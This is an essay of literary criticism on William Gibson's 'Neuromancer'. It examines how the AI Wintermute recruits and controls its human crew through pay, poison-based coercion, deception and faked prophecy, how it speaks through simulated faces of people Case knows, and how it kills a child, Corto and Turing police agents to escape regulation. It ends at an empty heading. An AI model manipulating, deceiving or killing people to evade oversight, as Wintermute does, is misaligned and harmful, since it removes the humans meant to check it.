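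*Something Bigger* argues that Wintermute discarded Armitage once he had served his purpose. The timing fits, since Molly was inside the villa, the icebreaker was running, and Wintermute already knew the antidote because it had told Armitage what to use. But Corto had also become dangerous. He had destroyed a computer, he controlled the grapples that held the tug, and he was about to leave in a lifeboat, eager to tell everyone how he had been betrayed, with the Turing police probably on their way. This gave Wintermute a reason to stop him even if it would otherwise have spared him.

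That explains the killing but does not excuse it. If Wintermute had left the failsafe alone, the lifeboat should not have launched, and Corto would have stayed on the yacht, alive and raving. This would have put the merger at risk, and Wintermute shows no sign of having considered anything else. The charge that Wintermute used Corto is therefore the stronger one, because his recovery lasted as long as it helped the run, and Wintermute killed him when his survival threatened it.

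Case is hardly more tender toward Corto. He pleads with him not to launch, while also demanding the name of the enzyme that will save Case from the poison. When Case realises what is about to happen, he screams at Wintermute, "don't do this to me!"

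## How the crew is hired and kept obedient

Armitage represents Wintermute in public, but he cannot cut through ICE, fight his way into a villa or charm an heiress. Wintermute has to find people who can, and it studies them closely before anyone approaches them. Molly has seen Case's profile by the time she meets him. She has also looked once at what she calls the shopping list, which names the Flatline's construct, some equipment and "one certified psychopath", Peter Riviera.

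### Case: a cure and a new dependency

In chapter 2 Armitage tells Case that "we" have built a detailed model of him. They bought information on each of his aliases and ran it through military software. Armitage says that, based on the results, Case is suicidal and has a month to live, and that he will need a new pancreas within a year according to a medical projection. Case asks who "we" are, and Armitage instead asks what he would say to having his nerves repaired. Case is shivering and wants to hear the terms at once. Armitage says only that the terms are much like what Case is used to.

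Molly thinks the offer makes no commercial sense. She tells Case that the surgical program used to pay the clinic would have bought twenty world-class hackers, and that he was good, "but not that good". Wintermute probably chose him partly because the Flatline had trained him, so the two can work together from the first day. Another likely reason is that a healthy hacker could have left for other work.

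Without Case's agreement, the surgeons also put poison in his body and fit a pancreas and liver implants that stop amphetamine and cocaine from affecting him. He discovers the change to his metabolism when he swallows a pill in a Chiba bar and feels nothing. Armitage later says this has freed him from a dangerous dependency, and Case replies that he was enjoying it. "Good, because you have a new one," Armitage answers, and tells him about the poison.

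The fifteen sacs are bonded to the lining of Case's main arteries and contain the toxin that first crippled him. The remedy is an injected enzyme that dissolves the bond without opening the sacs, followed by a complete change of blood. After explaining this, Armitage sends Case down to the freight elevator to collect his new deck and tells him it will be like Christmas morning.

Taciuch, in *Neuromancer Part 2*, calls the arrangement blackmail. This is accurate but leaves out the earlier deception that made the blackmail possible. Case accepted the job believing that his nerves would be permanently repaired, without knowing that the repair could be reversed.

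The threat does not have to be true to work. When Case asks Molly whether she believes it, she says, "Maybe, maybe not. Works either way." She adds that no scan would pick up anything so subtle. The Finn checks them both for implants that day and tells Case he has no listening devices or bombs in his head, but laughs at the idea that his equipment could detect biological implants. In Istanbul, after Case asks for more information about the job, Armitage prods him in the chest and says that the sacs are starting to wear, "but you don't know how much".

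The threat backfires when Armitage goes mad. Case thinks only Armitage can remove the poison, so he has a reason to go after him on the yacht instead of continuing the run. Wintermute has to assure Case that he will still get what he was promised. By the coda the poison is gone, as promised.

It is also hard to say how much of Case's obedience the poison explains. Molly doubts that he minds it much, because she has watched him stroking the new deck. In chapter 14, with three Turing agents dead and more on the way, Case suggests getting out, and the Flatline asks if he doesn't want to see what the Chinese icebreaker can do. Case looks at the ICE in front of him and decides to go ahead. Neither of them mentions the poison sacs.

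The attempt to keep Case off drugs fails completely. His new pancreas was designed to block the drugs he was known to take, so in chapter 10 he asks a young couple at the hotel in Freeside for a stimulant that is neither cocaine nor amphetamine. They sell him betaphenethylamine, which his new organs let through. At dinner that night he is too ill to eat. A second dose keeps him wandering the streets until morning, when he returns to his room and finds the Turing police.

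### Molly: pay, pride and hatred

When Case asks Molly what Armitage is holding over her, she says it is only professional pride. When he presses her, she calls herself "an easy make". She thinks people who are good at something are what they do, so Case has to enter cyberspace and she has to fight. She gets paid, and the novel shows nobody threatening her. But Armitage is a front, and until chapter 5 she doesn't know who is giving him his orders.

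Taciuch suspects that pride is not the whole truth, and in chapter 11 Molly tells Case how she paid for her blades and reflexes. She worked in a brothel where a chip switched off her awareness while software ran her body. The chip was incompatible with her new implants, and memories of the work began to reach her as bad dreams. When the owner found out what she was spending her wages on, he secretly switched her to a violent program and rented her to customers who wanted violence. One night she regained awareness and found herself and a senator covered in blood beside a dead woman. She killed the senator.

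Molly tells this story a few hours after Riviera performs a piece called "The Doll" at a Freeside restaurant. In it he imagines a woman on a bed, one limb at a time, until she is complete and has Molly's face. He has sex with her, and she begins to tear him open with Molly's blades. Molly walked out because she might otherwise have killed him. She thinks Wintermute arranged the performance. "I guess it wants me to hate him real bad," she says, so that she will be in the right mood to go into the villa after him.

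Taciuch, in *Neuromancer Part 3*, accepts that Riviera's show was designed to enrage Molly. Some evidence supports this. Riviera dedicates the piece to 3Jane "and to another lady", and it closely resembles a past that Molly doesn't advertise but that a thorough profile might contain. When Case asks why Riviera did it, Armitage tells him to get some sleep. But Riviera has been baiting Molly since they left Istanbul and needs no orders to be cruel. The show was also meant to interest 3Jane, and it succeeded, because Riviera is inside the villa that same night. Wintermute may have given him the idea or may only have let him go ahead.

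Whichever is true, Molly goes where Wintermute wants, even though she believes it is making her hate Riviera to get her there. The manipulation can still work after she notices it because she has good reasons to hate him, no matter who set up the situation.

### Riviera: a traitor hired to betray

The crew needs somebody to open the villa from the inside. At the briefing in Zion, Armitage tells Riviera to get an invitation and then make sure Molly gets in. Brians describes the job as seducing 3Jane into giving up the secrets of the entrance. She is a promising target because, according to one of Case's acquaintances in Freeside, she is bored at home and likes parties, and her father lets her out only with her bodyguard. Riviera is handsome, and he can make an audience see whatever he imagines.

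Molly, who has read Peter Riviera's file, calls him "a kind of compulsive Judas". He can take sexual pleasure only in betraying someone who already loves him. During three years in Istanbul he handed eighteen young women to the secret police. If he wanted a woman who wasn't political, he made sure she became so. According to the file, about one person in a couple of million is like him.

Armitage has Riviera captured before offering him anything. Armitage's contact in the secret police, Terzibashjian, gets officers to take an interest in Riviera's hotel performances, which makes the management nervous. Terzibashjian also learns the route Riviera takes each night to his drug dealer, and the crew waits for him in an alley. Riviera distracts them by projecting an image of a monster bursting out of his back, then shoots off most of Terzibashjian's middle finger before Molly brings Riviera down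 with a drugged dart. While Riviera is unconscious, the Finn inspects his implants to make sure Armitage is getting his money's worth.

The next day Riviera is browsing in the hotel gift shop, ready to travel. Gibson writes that Armitage "pressured" him into joining but does not say how. Riviera apparently cannot work without a mixture of cocaine and meperidine, an opioid, and the crew uses it to manage him from then on. Molly buys it and hands it out. In Freeside she asks what would happen if she refused. Riviera glances at Armitage, who tells her to hand it over.

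Molly's control of Riviera's drug supply also lets her poison the drugs later. Before they leave Istanbul, she tells Case that she will need "some special insurance on that Peter", and that night she goes out to buy his drugs. If she was already thinking of poisoning them, Wintermute had little need for Riviera's cabaret show to turn her against him.

### The Flatline: a dead man's fee

Molly carries the Flatline out of a vault without recruiting him first. When Case switches him on and proposes a job, he asks whether he has a choice. Case asked Molly much the same question two chapters earlier. The Flatline is a construct, a fixed recording that forgets each conversation when the power goes off unless it is connected to a memory bank. At their first meeting, Case disconnects him briefly and has to introduce himself again.

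Threats would not work on the Dixie Flatline, the recorded personality of a dead hacker. In chapter 8 he tells Case that what bothers him about being dead is that nothing bothers him. He compares himself to a man he knew in a Siberian prison camp, who lost a thumb to frostbite and lay awake because the missing thumb itched. He then asks Case to "erase this goddam thing" when the job is over.

Wintermute's side promises to erase the Flatline in return for his help. This is a strange reward, because the Turing police would have erased him without asking for anything. They tell Case that they intend to destroy the construct with a pulse weapon, but the Flatline never gets a chance to consider that alternative. After the run he seems to have disappeared, though on the last pages Case hears a laugh in cyberspace that sounds like his, so somebody may have kept a copy.

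### Zion: a voice with good taste in music

Armitage brings the crew to Zion to practise working without gravity, and because a battered local tug makes good cover. The colony rents them space. Its elders admit to "a certain involvement" in smuggling and have no regard for outside law. Money might well have secured their help, but Wintermute has already tried another approach.

The elders listen to many radio frequencies and believe that the Final Days are near and that voices will announce them. Thirty hours before the crew docked, an unfamiliar voice played them "a mighty dub", the bass-heavy reggae that the colony uses for worship. The voice told them to help the crew, who might serve as "a tool of Final Days", and to send the pilot Maelcum with them to Freeside. Case explains that the voice was an AI, which probably went through their music banks and made up something it thought they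 would like. One elder replies that Babylon, their name for the corrupt world outside, is the mother of many demons.

The voice does not seem to have lied about its name, since the elders call it "Winter Mute". Wintermute deceived them by speaking where they were listening for prophecy and letting them conclude that they had heard it. They are only partly convinced. They send Maelcum as instructed, but they also send a second man, Aerol, in his own ship to keep watch, and they say they may have been mistaken.

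The African-American science fiction novelist Samuel R. Delany admired *Neuromancer* but objected strongly to its portrayal of the Zionites. He saw them as a stereotyped, marginal group with "shrunken hearts" whom Wintermute easily manipulates, and he thought the book treated their religion superficially. Gibson does write that the colony's founders, five construction workers who refused to return to Earth, suffered bone loss and heart shrinkage before they had artificial gravity. Even as a medical detail, this can be insulting, and Delany was entitled to notice that Gibson applied it to the Zionites.

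The claim that the Zionites are easily manipulated is less well supported. Their elders doubt the voice from the start, and in chapter 16 they decide that it is surely a false prophet and order both pilots home. No other group in the story withdraws its labour from Wintermute. Case and Molly carry on, although they know much more about their employer by then.

But the refusal does not last. Maelcum offers to take Case home with him. Case answers that Molly is inside the villa, and that "if there's any Babylon, man, that's it". Maelcum asks whether she is Case's woman, smiles when Case swears that he is staying, and declares that the tug is his and he is not running. Case may be sincere, but he is appealing to the same belief that Wintermute used. The critic Tom Moylan has written that Gibson's trilogy includes racial outsiders mainly in the role of "happy helper", and the description fits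 Maelcum uncomfortably well. Delany's complaint is therefore stronger as a criticism of the Zionites' role than of their gullibility.

### Which lever works on whom

Wintermute uses more than one kind of influence on most of the crew. One entry below, the attempt to make Molly angry, is not payment, coercion, deception or an appeal to belief.

| Recruit | Lever | Kind | How well it works |
|---|---|---|---|
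| Case | Repaired nerves, a new deck, money | Payment | Very well; he wants the work for its own sake |
| Case | The toxin sacs | Coercion | Well, until Armitage goes mad |
| Case and Molly | Armitage posing as the man in charge | Deception | Fails by chapter 5 |
| Molly | Pay, and a job that suits her | Payment | Well |
| Molly | Riviera's show, if her theory is right | Manipulation through anger | She goes in, but with a purpose of her own |
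| Riviera | Abduction and pressure from Armitage | Coercion | Only while he is with the crew |
| Riviera | A supply of drugs | Payment, with an implied threat to stop it | Only while he is with the crew |
| The Flatline | Erasure when the job is over | Payment | Well |
| The Zion elders | A voice and music that sound like prophecy | Appeal to belief, helped by deception | For a while; they later call it false |
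| The Zion elders | Rent | Payment | Does not stop them leaving |

### Situations and plans

In chapter 9, Wintermute tells Case that it prefers situations to plans and that improvising is its greatest talent. It adds that it has "had to deal with givens" and that it can sort a great deal of information very quickly. It found people who already had the wish or the weakness it needed. Riviera was already treacherous, and the elders already had their religion.

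Taciuch writes that Wintermute created Case's anger to motivate him, but in the novel Wintermute seems to have caused it by mistake and then found a use for it. Case traces the anger to chapter 9, when Wintermute lets him meet a simulated Linda Lee and then takes her away. Wintermute apologises at the time and says it slipped. By chapter 14 it is telling Case that his hatred is good, that he should direct it at the Tessier-Ashpools, and that he has to hate somebody before the job is over. According to Brians, Case does need hatred to get through the final barriers in chapter 23.

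Wang is describing this side of Wintermute when he says its power lies in giving the right information at the right time and place. He goes too far when he says that all its victims lack the self-awareness to see the truth behind their actions. That is a fair description of Armitage, but in chapter 11 Molly and Case sit in a brothel cubicle and compare notes on what Wintermute wants each of them to feel.

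Much of the hiring looks planned. Somebody had to design the sacs and the special pancreas before Case went under anaesthetic. When Armitage approached Case, he already had the surgical program to offer and had apparently arranged for the Chinese virus. Wintermute had also left a key waiting in a drawer for years. It seems to plan its resources and improvise with people. It also had a reason to play down the planning to Case, who might work more willingly for an employer who seemed to be improvising than for one who had foreseen his every move.

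### Where the method fails

Molly has been trying to find out who is behind Armitage since the day she signed on. She looked up Screaming Fist and persuaded Armitage to hire her old friend the Finn as the crew's technician. She assumes somebody is listening, so she signals Case to keep quiet and rents the Finn's screened room, by the second, when she wants to talk. Then she makes a side deal with the Panther Moderns, whom Armitage is already paying for the Sense/Net theft, offering them money if they can find out who is running him. Within hours of the theft, the crew's first job, she learns that it is Wintermute.

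Wintermute may have wanted Case and Molly to know about it. Lupus Yonderboy tells Case that he has a message, "Wintermute", and repeats the word when Case asks who it is from. He may only be repeating the answer that Molly paid for, or he may be naming the sender. Molly's curiosity later helps Wintermute. In Istanbul she kicks a pebble into a pond and says that they are out among the ripples, where "we can't see the rock that hit the center", and she wants Case to talk to the AI. He hangs up when it telephones, but on the way to Freeside she makes him try again, and Wintermute gets the conversation it had been waiting for.

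The profiles also fail. After Riviera's show, with Molly missing, Case has the Flatline break into Freeside's hotel and security records to find her. Wintermute appears on the window of his room to complain that the Flatline is "ringing bells all over Freeside", and that this is "outside the profile". The software has predicted what a suicidal addict would do, but Case is acting as though he wants Molly back.

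Wintermute hired Molly for her aggression, but it cannot choose where she directs it. She threatens Terzibashjian, Armitage's contact in Istanbul, with a gun over breakfast, insults him after the ambush and promises to kill him if they meet again. The Turing agent Roland later tells Case that the crew was very easy to trace in Istanbul because "the woman" had alienated this contact.

Riviera does the most damage. The plan requires him to win 3Jane's affection and then betray her, and according to his file he enjoys betraying people who love him. In chapter 18 he sides with her against the crew instead. Inside the villa Armitage can no longer threaten him, and 3Jane is rich, amused by cruelty and in need of company. The file was right that he would betray somebody, but it didn't help predict whom. Nobody in the crew loved him, so based on the file he should have been less tempted to betray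 them than 3Jane.

Molly then attacks Riviera and the bodyguard, Hideo, beside the villa's pool, and Brians reads this as her pursuing an agenda of her own. She has reason to hate both men. A cloned assassin like Hideo killed Johnny, the lover she tells Case about in chapter 15, and Riviera used her image in his show "The Doll". The attack fails and she is taken prisoner. If Wintermute encouraged her hatred to get her into the villa, it may have helped to wreck its own plan.

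Armitage planned for Case and Maelcum to stay on the tug, but they go into the villa because Molly is there. The crew was never briefed for this, and it suits Wintermute very well.

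## Speaking through the faces of people Case knows

Case and Maelcum enter the villa because Wintermute appears on a monitor in their tug and tells them to. Wintermute looks and talks like the Finn, who went home to New York after Istanbul. Case is not surprised, since for nine chapters Wintermute has been coming to him as people he knows. Only its first approach, which failed within seconds, used no borrowed identity.

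### A voice on a pay phone

At the end of chapter 7, Case is waiting in the lobby of the Istanbul Hilton to leave for the airport. He goes to buy cigarettes from a vending machine beside a row of pay phones. The nearest phone rings while he is feeding in coins, and he picks it up without thinking. He hears tiny voices on an orbital link and a sound like wind, then a synthetic voice that greets him by name, introduces itself as Wintermute and tells him it is time they talked. Case drops a coin. The voice asks whether he doesn't want to talk, and he hangs up. Each phone in the row rings once as he walks back past it.

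Wintermute wants only a conversation at this point, and it is open about who is calling. But Case can tell from the ringing phones that it knows exactly where he is. He later lies to Molly, saying that it could have been anybody, and she guesses that he was scared.

### Linda Lee, then Julius Deane

In chapter 9, Case approaches Wintermute in cyberspace and wakes in a wet alley in Chiba with no idea how he got there. He finds Linda Lee in the arcade where they first met. She gives him a cigarette and offers him somewhere to sleep. He has forgotten that she is dead and that his body is on a tug near Freeside. Then the scene freezes, his memory returns, and she is gone. Wintermute later explains that it had hoped to speak through her, but it was building the scene from Case's memories, and their "emotional charge" made this difficult.

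Wintermute's second attempt is more careful. On the empty street Case finds a pack of cigarettes and a book of matches advertising Julius Deane's import business. He says aloud that he gets the message and walks to Deane's office, which is also empty. He takes a revolver from under the desk and fires it into the desk. Deane steps out of the shadows in a three-piece suit only after he fires, and asks him to stop.

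Deane is a sensible choice because Case already goes to him for information. In chapter 1 Case asks him whether a dealer wants him dead, and in chapter 2 he asks about Screaming Fist. The false Deane also answers Case's questions. He confirms the story of Corto, warns that Corto will soon break down, and says he will be counting on Case. Wintermute apparently wants Case's loyalty before that happens. Case shoots the figure in the mouth.

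### Lonny Zone on the window

Lonny Zone is the resident pimp at the Chatsubo, the bar in Chiba where Case used to drink. In chapter 11, Wintermute appears as Zone on the holographic window of Case's hotel room in Freeside, because it wants the Flatline to stop searching for Molly.

Zone refuses to say where Molly is and remarks that Case keeps losing his women. He denies that he told Deane to have Linda killed, then says that "Lindas are a generic product in my line of work". Zone says Linda robbed Case because she loved him and wanted him to care. Case punches the glass, and Zone tells him not to damage his hands because he will soon need them.

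Brians compares Wintermute here to the villain of an old melodrama, who controls the hero by endangering the woman he cares about. The comparison fits Wintermute's cruelty, but Molly is in no danger from Wintermute that night. She is in a rented cubicle, where it is briefing her on the villa through another screen. Wintermute also fails to control Case in this scene, because the Flatline has found the address by the time Zone vanishes, and Case goes to find her that same night.

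### The Finn

From chapter 14 onwards, Wintermute mostly appears as the Finn. Case has just started the Chinese virus and presses the switch that should connect him to Molly's senses, but he lands on a heap of old magazines in the Finn's shop. Wintermute wants to redirect Case's hatred towards the Tessier-Ashpools, show him the terminal where somebody must speak the password, and warn him about Armitage. Case swears at it and complains that its habit of "coming on like people I know" gets on his nerves. Then he follows it through a blanket at the back of the shop into a simulation of the villa. The Flatline later tells Case that his brain stopped for five seconds.

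In chapter 17 Wintermute appears to Case as the Finn in open cyberspace, walking along a bridge the virus has built, with his hands in his jacket pockets. Wintermute says it has never tried this before. The Flatline also sees the figure and finds it funny. Case wants to know why Armitage is dead and who will now deal with the poison in Case's arteries, while Wintermute wants him to keep working. It compares itself to the salmon and promises that he will be paid. Case would like to strangle it but carries on with the run.

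The remaining contacts are shorter and more practical. On the tug's monitor in chapter 18, the Finn orders Case to find 3Jane, get the word out of her, kill Riviera and take the key from Molly. Case replies gleefully that Wintermute has ruined its own plan, because killing Armitage left the tug locked to the yacht. Maelcum points out that a tug can tow a yacht. In chapter 19 the Finn, on a screen inside the villa, tells Case which socket to use. In chapter 23, as Case flies the virus at the last defences, he hears only the Finn's voice, telling him that hate will get him through, and smells his Cuban cigarettes. When Case asks whom he should hate, the voice asks him whom he loves, and Case attacks, "fueled by self-loathing".

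### How Wintermute makes a face

The simulations reach Case through the simstim unit in his deck. In chapter 14, Wintermute explains where it gets the material: "I tap you, sort it out, and feed it back in." The shop contains every part of the real one that Case has seen. When he objects that his memory isn't that good, Wintermute replies that everybody's is, but that few people other than artists can access it. Case has never been to the villa, so Wintermute's copy of it lacks detail except in one corridor, which he has seen through Molly's eyes.

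Case then asks whether Wintermute can read his mind. It replies that it can access his memory, but that this is "not the same as your mind". The answer fits its dealings with him, since it can reproduce a shop he once visited but did not expect him to go looking for Molly.

Memory gives Wintermute a person's appearance and voice, but it needs something more to reproduce his manner. In chapter 17, Molly recalls what Wintermute told her in the cubicle in Freeside. She says it uses "real profiles as valves" to gear itself down to a level at which people can talk to it, and calls such a profile a template. In chapter 18, Wintermute similarly tells Case that the faces are not masks and that it needs them because it has hardly any personality of its own.

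### The burning bush

Wintermute's best-known remark about its faces is a joke. In the Finn's shop, in chapter 14, it tells Case that appearing this way is better for him and asks whether he would rather it came to him in the matrix "like a burning bush". Brians notes that this refers to the third chapter of Exodus, where God speaks to Moses from a bush that burns without burning up. Moses knows the speaker is not the bush, and he hides his face because he is afraid to look at God. God needs to appear as something a man can stand in front of, and the bush serves that purpose.

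The comparison is vain, but it also defends the practice well. In the matrix Wintermute looks like a plain white cube, and a talking cube would be as artificial as the Finn, so Wintermute has no way to drop the act and appear as itself, though Case imagines it could. Gibson may also have had the rest of the biblical chapter in mind. When Moses asks God's name, God answers "I am that I am", and a few minutes after the joke Wintermute describes itself as "that which knoweth not the word".

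Wintermute mentions the burning bush again at the end of the same conversation, this time as a warning. It says that its "other lobe" has noticed the run and that "one burning bush looks pretty much like another". Brians calls this speech highly ambiguous and leaves his students to puzzle it out. Chapter 20 supplies a meaning. The Finn appears on a screen in the villa's library and tells Case to connect his deck. The little robot that has been guiding Case attacks his ankle, but he knocks it aside, connects, and finds himself on Neuromancer's beach with another Linda Lee. There he realizes that the Finn on the screen was Neuromancer and that Wintermute had used the robot to try to stop him.

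### Why it changes faces

Wintermute never says why it doesn't keep to one face, but the order of events suggests that it is looking for one that works. Linda upsets Case too much, and her scene collapses. Deane lasts for one conversation, which leaves him dead on the floor, and that night Case begins to suspect the real Deane of having Linda killed. Zone provokes Case into punching a window. The Finn has none of these drawbacks. Case has no quarrel with him, and he is an old friend of Molly's, so Wintermute can use the same face to brief them both.

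Case eventually chooses Wintermute's face himself. In chapter 19 he asks the Finn on the screen, "Do you have to look like that, man?" The picture changes line by line into Lonny Zone, who offers to be anything Case wants. Case tells it to go back to the Finn.

The same speaker seems to be behind every face. Deane compares himself to part of a man whose lobes have been severed, and five chapters later the Finn talks about his other lobe.

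### True, false and withheld

The table covers the main things Wintermute tells Case or keeps from him, checked against what other characters report and what happens later. It includes the arcade scene, where Wintermute deceives Case by arranging what he sees.

| What Wintermute tells or shows Case | Chapter | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Corto will soon come apart | 9 | True; he does so in chapter 16 |
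| It is only part of a larger, potential mind | 9 | True; the merger produces that mind |
| Linda robbed Case because she loved him | 11 | Probably true in part; Neuromancer says she wanted him to pursue her, but her likeness on the beach says she needed money |
| Its other lobe has noticed the run | 14 | True; Neuromancer traps Case in chapter 20 |
| He will get his payoff | 17 | True; he is rich and free of the poison in the coda |
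| It did not have Linda killed | 11 | Unsettled; nobody contradicts it, and nobody confirms it |
| It will cease to exist after the run, or parts of it will survive | 14, 17 | Inconsistent; Neuromancer says that Wintermute will die "in one sense" |
| Linda is alive in the arcade | 9 | False |
| The Turing agents would have killed him without a second thought | 14 | Misleading; they offered to let him testify instead |
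| Where Molly is | 11 | Withheld openly |
| The enzyme that will free him from the poison | 17 | Withheld openly, until the job is done |
| What the Flatline's payoff will be | 17 | Withheld; it says only that he will get it |
| That it planted one of his dreams | 10 | Withheld until chapter 14 |

The arcade is the only plain falsehood in the list. The list can only include lies that the plot exposes, and Wintermute may have told other lies about matters on which nobody else reports. Even so, Wintermute had many chances to tell Case comforting lies. It could have blamed Armitage's death on an accident, but it admitted killing him.

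Honesty is unlikely to be the reason, since Wintermute deceives other people without hesitation. When the tug docks at the villa, Wintermute broadcasts false codes and shows the doorman a picture of 3Jane's brother arriving. That deception only has to last about a minute, but Case has to act on Wintermute's information for hours and can check it with the Flatline and Molly. A false direction could also wreck the run.

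Wintermute relies mainly on choosing which truths to tell and when, much as Wang argues. It explains the password and the terminal only after Case has started the virus, when three Turing agents are dead, more are on the way, and he can hardly back out. It tells him that Armitage is starting to go, and when Case asks what that means, the room folds up and vanishes. The remark it makes about love as Zone may well be accurate, but it makes it while Case is frantic about another woman, when it is bound to hurt.

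Some of Wintermute's candour is harder to explain. In chapter 17 it says that 3Jane worked out how to tamper with her father's freezer, then adds that it gave her hints. Nobody had asked, and Wintermute gains nothing obvious by admitting it. It may see no reason to hide such things.

### Whether a borrowed face deceives him

In the arcade, Wintermute deceives Case by arranging what he sees so that he believes he is with Linda. The Finn in the library deceives him too, but that Finn is Neuromancer. The trick works because Case has grown used to assuming that the Finn is Wintermute.

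Everywhere else, Case knows he is talking to Wintermute, so these conversations don't deceive him about its identity. "Wintermute" is almost the first word he says to Zone on the window and to the Finn in the shop. Deane admits what he is before he sits down.

Case still reacts to the face even when he knows the truth. In the shop he asks, "Can you read my mind, Finn?" and has to correct himself. After shooting the false Deane, he keeps telling himself that it wasn't Deane, but the image of the shattered head still troubles him. Molly, who is more guarded than Case, says she could almost take the figure on her screen for the Finn "if I wasn't careful". Both respond to the face before they have time to think, and then have to make an effort to take the response back.

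### Interface or pressure

The best evidence that the faces are an interface comes from the other AI, Neuromancer, which has no reason to defend Wintermute. In chapter 23 it tells Case, "I need no mask to speak with you. Unlike my brother." This agrees with Taciuch's view that Wintermute has no self before the merger. Wintermute also changes face when Case asks, which would be strange if the face were a weapon. And it appears as the Finn in front of Maelcum, who doesn't know the Finn.

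The pay phone call complicates this reading, since Wintermute spoke there without imitating anyone. But it managed only a few short sentences, all about wanting to talk, and perhaps it can do no more without a template.

The argument that Wintermute was putting emotional pressure on Case rests on whom it chose to imitate. Its need for a personality doesn't explain why it chose Case's dead girlfriend first, or why Zone behaves as he does. In chapter 1 the real Zone is a placid addict who moves slowly and says very little. The Zone on the window moves in the same way but talks at length, and nearly everything he says is meant to wound. If a template only carries a person's manner, the malice came from Wintermute.

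*Wintermute, Neuromancer and Manipulation* (2015), a student post on a Vanderbilt University site, describes the faces as vessels that Wintermute uses to tell Case what it wants, and says that Wintermute disposes of the empty bodies afterwards. That fits Armitage better than the faces, which have no bodies. Wintermute's impressions do not harm the real Deane, Zone and Finn, and the only figure anyone destroys is the false Deane, whom Case shoots.

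Both readings are partly right, because they answer different questions. Wintermute probably does need a personality to hold a conversation, but it chooses which one to use. With Linda and Zone it chose people who would hurt Case, and with the Finn it chose someone he could work with. Its most manipulative contact with him involved no face. In chapter 10 Case dreams about a wasps' nest that he burned as a teenager, and sees the Tessier-Ashpool logo on the side of the nest. Wintermute later admits that it took the memory from him and sent the dream through the hotel window while he slept, which left him unable to recognise the speaker or end the contact.

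In the coda, the merged mind appears as the Finn again, on the wall screen of another hotel room, with teeth the size of pillows. It now includes Neuromancer, so it should be able to create a personality of its own without a template. It may be using the Finn only because Case once asked for that face. It no longer needs Case and asks him for nothing. After the screen goes blank, Case throws a steel star into it and says, "I don't need you." Wintermute had told him in the shop in chapter 14 that he did.

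## The killings, Neuromancer's resistance and the password

By the time Case starts the icebreaker, Wintermute has killed a child and three police agents, and it kills Armitage a few hours later. Responsibility for two other deaths, old Ashpool's and Linda Lee's, is harder to assign because people did the killing and much of the evidence about the AIs' part comes from the AIs themselves.

### The boy with the key

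In chapter 15, Molly stands in the closet where a boy hid the Chubb key and repeats what Wintermute told her in Freeside. She says the boy was eight and that Wintermute killed him "so nobody would find it". Gibson doesn't name the boy or explain how he died. Wintermute presumably used one of the villa's own systems, since it controlled little else at the time. Two drawers above the key, Molly sees something small and brown that looks like a human finger bone, which nobody explains.

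Wintermute's word is the only evidence for the story, but it had no obvious reason to invent it. It needed Molly's help, and telling her about a dead child could only make her less willing to give it. The key also matters because 3Jane has never had one for the room with the terminal. She is surprised when Molly produces it, because she thought no duplicate existed. She had sent her bodyguard, Hideo, to look for the original among Ashpool's things, but he found nothing. The party reaches the locked door with about five minutes to spare.

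The boy had already done what Wintermute wanted. Wintermute killed him only because he knew where the key was and might tell somebody. This is the least excusable killing in the book, since there was no emergency and the boy was not trying to stop anything.

### The arrest in Freeside

Three Turing agents, Michèle, Roland and Pierre, arrest Case in chapter 13. They look like the tanned French teenagers he has seen around the hotel, but their youth is surgical, and their knuckles show that they are older. They know most of his story. They traced him from the Chiba clinic to the Sprawl, lost him, and caught up as he was leaving for Istanbul. They connected him with the riot at Sense/Net, and the company then checked its vault and found the Flatline missing. They are holding Armitage and know that his real name is Corto.

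Roland doubts that Case could carry out an operation without being told its target. Case is pretending not to know. In chapter 10 he told the Flatline that the run seemed to be against a Tessier-Ashpool AI, but he tells the agents that he is just hired help. The agents then say he can go to Switzerland, as a pawn in the trial of an AI, or to the Sprawl, where prosecutors can tie him to data theft and fourteen deaths. Michèle soon narrows his choices to testifying in Geneva or dying in the hotel room.

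She also makes a moral charge, telling him, "You have no care for your species." She says that men dreamed of pacts with demons for thousands of years and that such pacts are only now possible. She asks what his price was, and the reader knows it was the repair of his nerves.

Michèle has a point, because Case has never seriously asked what a freed AI might do. In his defence, he accepted the job before he knew an AI was behind it, and he has had poison in his arteries ever since. He doesn't defend himself, but gets dressed, thinks of the toxin sacs and decides to give in.

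Wintermute replies in chapter 14. It tells Case that people are always building models, such as stone circles, cathedrals and adding machines, and that if the run succeeds they will "have finally managed the real thing". On this view the merger completes a human project, so Case is betraying nobody. But Michèle worries about what the AI will do once it is free, and Wintermute does not address that. When it brings up her charge directly, it grins and says that it doesn't much matter.

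By then she is dead. The agents walk Case out of the hotel at gunpoint and onto an iron bridge over a canyon. A microlight with a silent electric motor dives at them, and its propeller takes off the top of Pierre's skull. Lying on her back, Michèle fires at it, but the aircraft hits the railing, cartwheels and sweeps her over the edge. Roland chases Case into the trees, where a gardening robot drops on him from the branches.

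No other deaths in the novel are more clearly linked to Wintermute. Case sees the attacks and blames Wintermute at once. When he accuses it in the next chapter, it shrugs and says, "Hadda. Hadda." It probably also killed the agents guarding Armitage. Case suggests this to Armitage, who only stares at him, and Taciuch agrees but qualifies the claim with "apparently". Nobody reports how many agents there were or how they died.

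The arrest would have ended the run, since the agents meant to remove Case and Armitage and wipe the Flatline. Killing the agents gained only a little time. The Flatline warns Case that there are plenty more agents, but the icebreaker needs only about six hours.

### Four hands in one death

Ashpool's death could be blamed on 3Jane, Wintermute, Molly or Ashpool himself. 3Jane altered the safety margins of his freezer, with hints from Wintermute. When the cores woke him, he had a cloned daughter thawed, cut her throat and took an overdose. Molly walked in while he was waiting for the overdose to work. After he passed out, she found the girl's body and shot a poisoned dart through his closed eyelid.

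The characters explain Ashpool's death differently. 3Jane first tells Molly, "You killed my father," and later calls it a suicide that she caused. In chapter 17, Wintermute tells Case that 3Jane basically did it, although Ashpool thought he had killed himself and Molly thinks she killed him. In the coda, Case pictures Wintermute as a spider, spinning Ashpool's death while Ashpool slept.

Case overstates Wintermute's control. Wintermute says Ashpool had been ready to die for a long time, mainly because he had murdered his wife, but kept going back into the freezer. It also says it had projected little chance that Molly would find him. Wintermute therefore helped a resentful daughter push her father towards something he already wanted. It is partly to blame for his death, though less than for the agents' deaths. Only Molly seems to care about the cloned girl's death, for which Wintermute may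 also be partly to blame if the tampering drove Ashpool to what he did on his last night.

The obstacle was Ashpool, an owner who was awake and had promised the cores that he would deal with the AIs. His son 8Jean was in Melbourne on business, a trip the Flatline bets Wintermute arranged. With Ashpool dead, the only family member awake in the villa was 3Jane, who knew the password.

### What happened to Linda Lee

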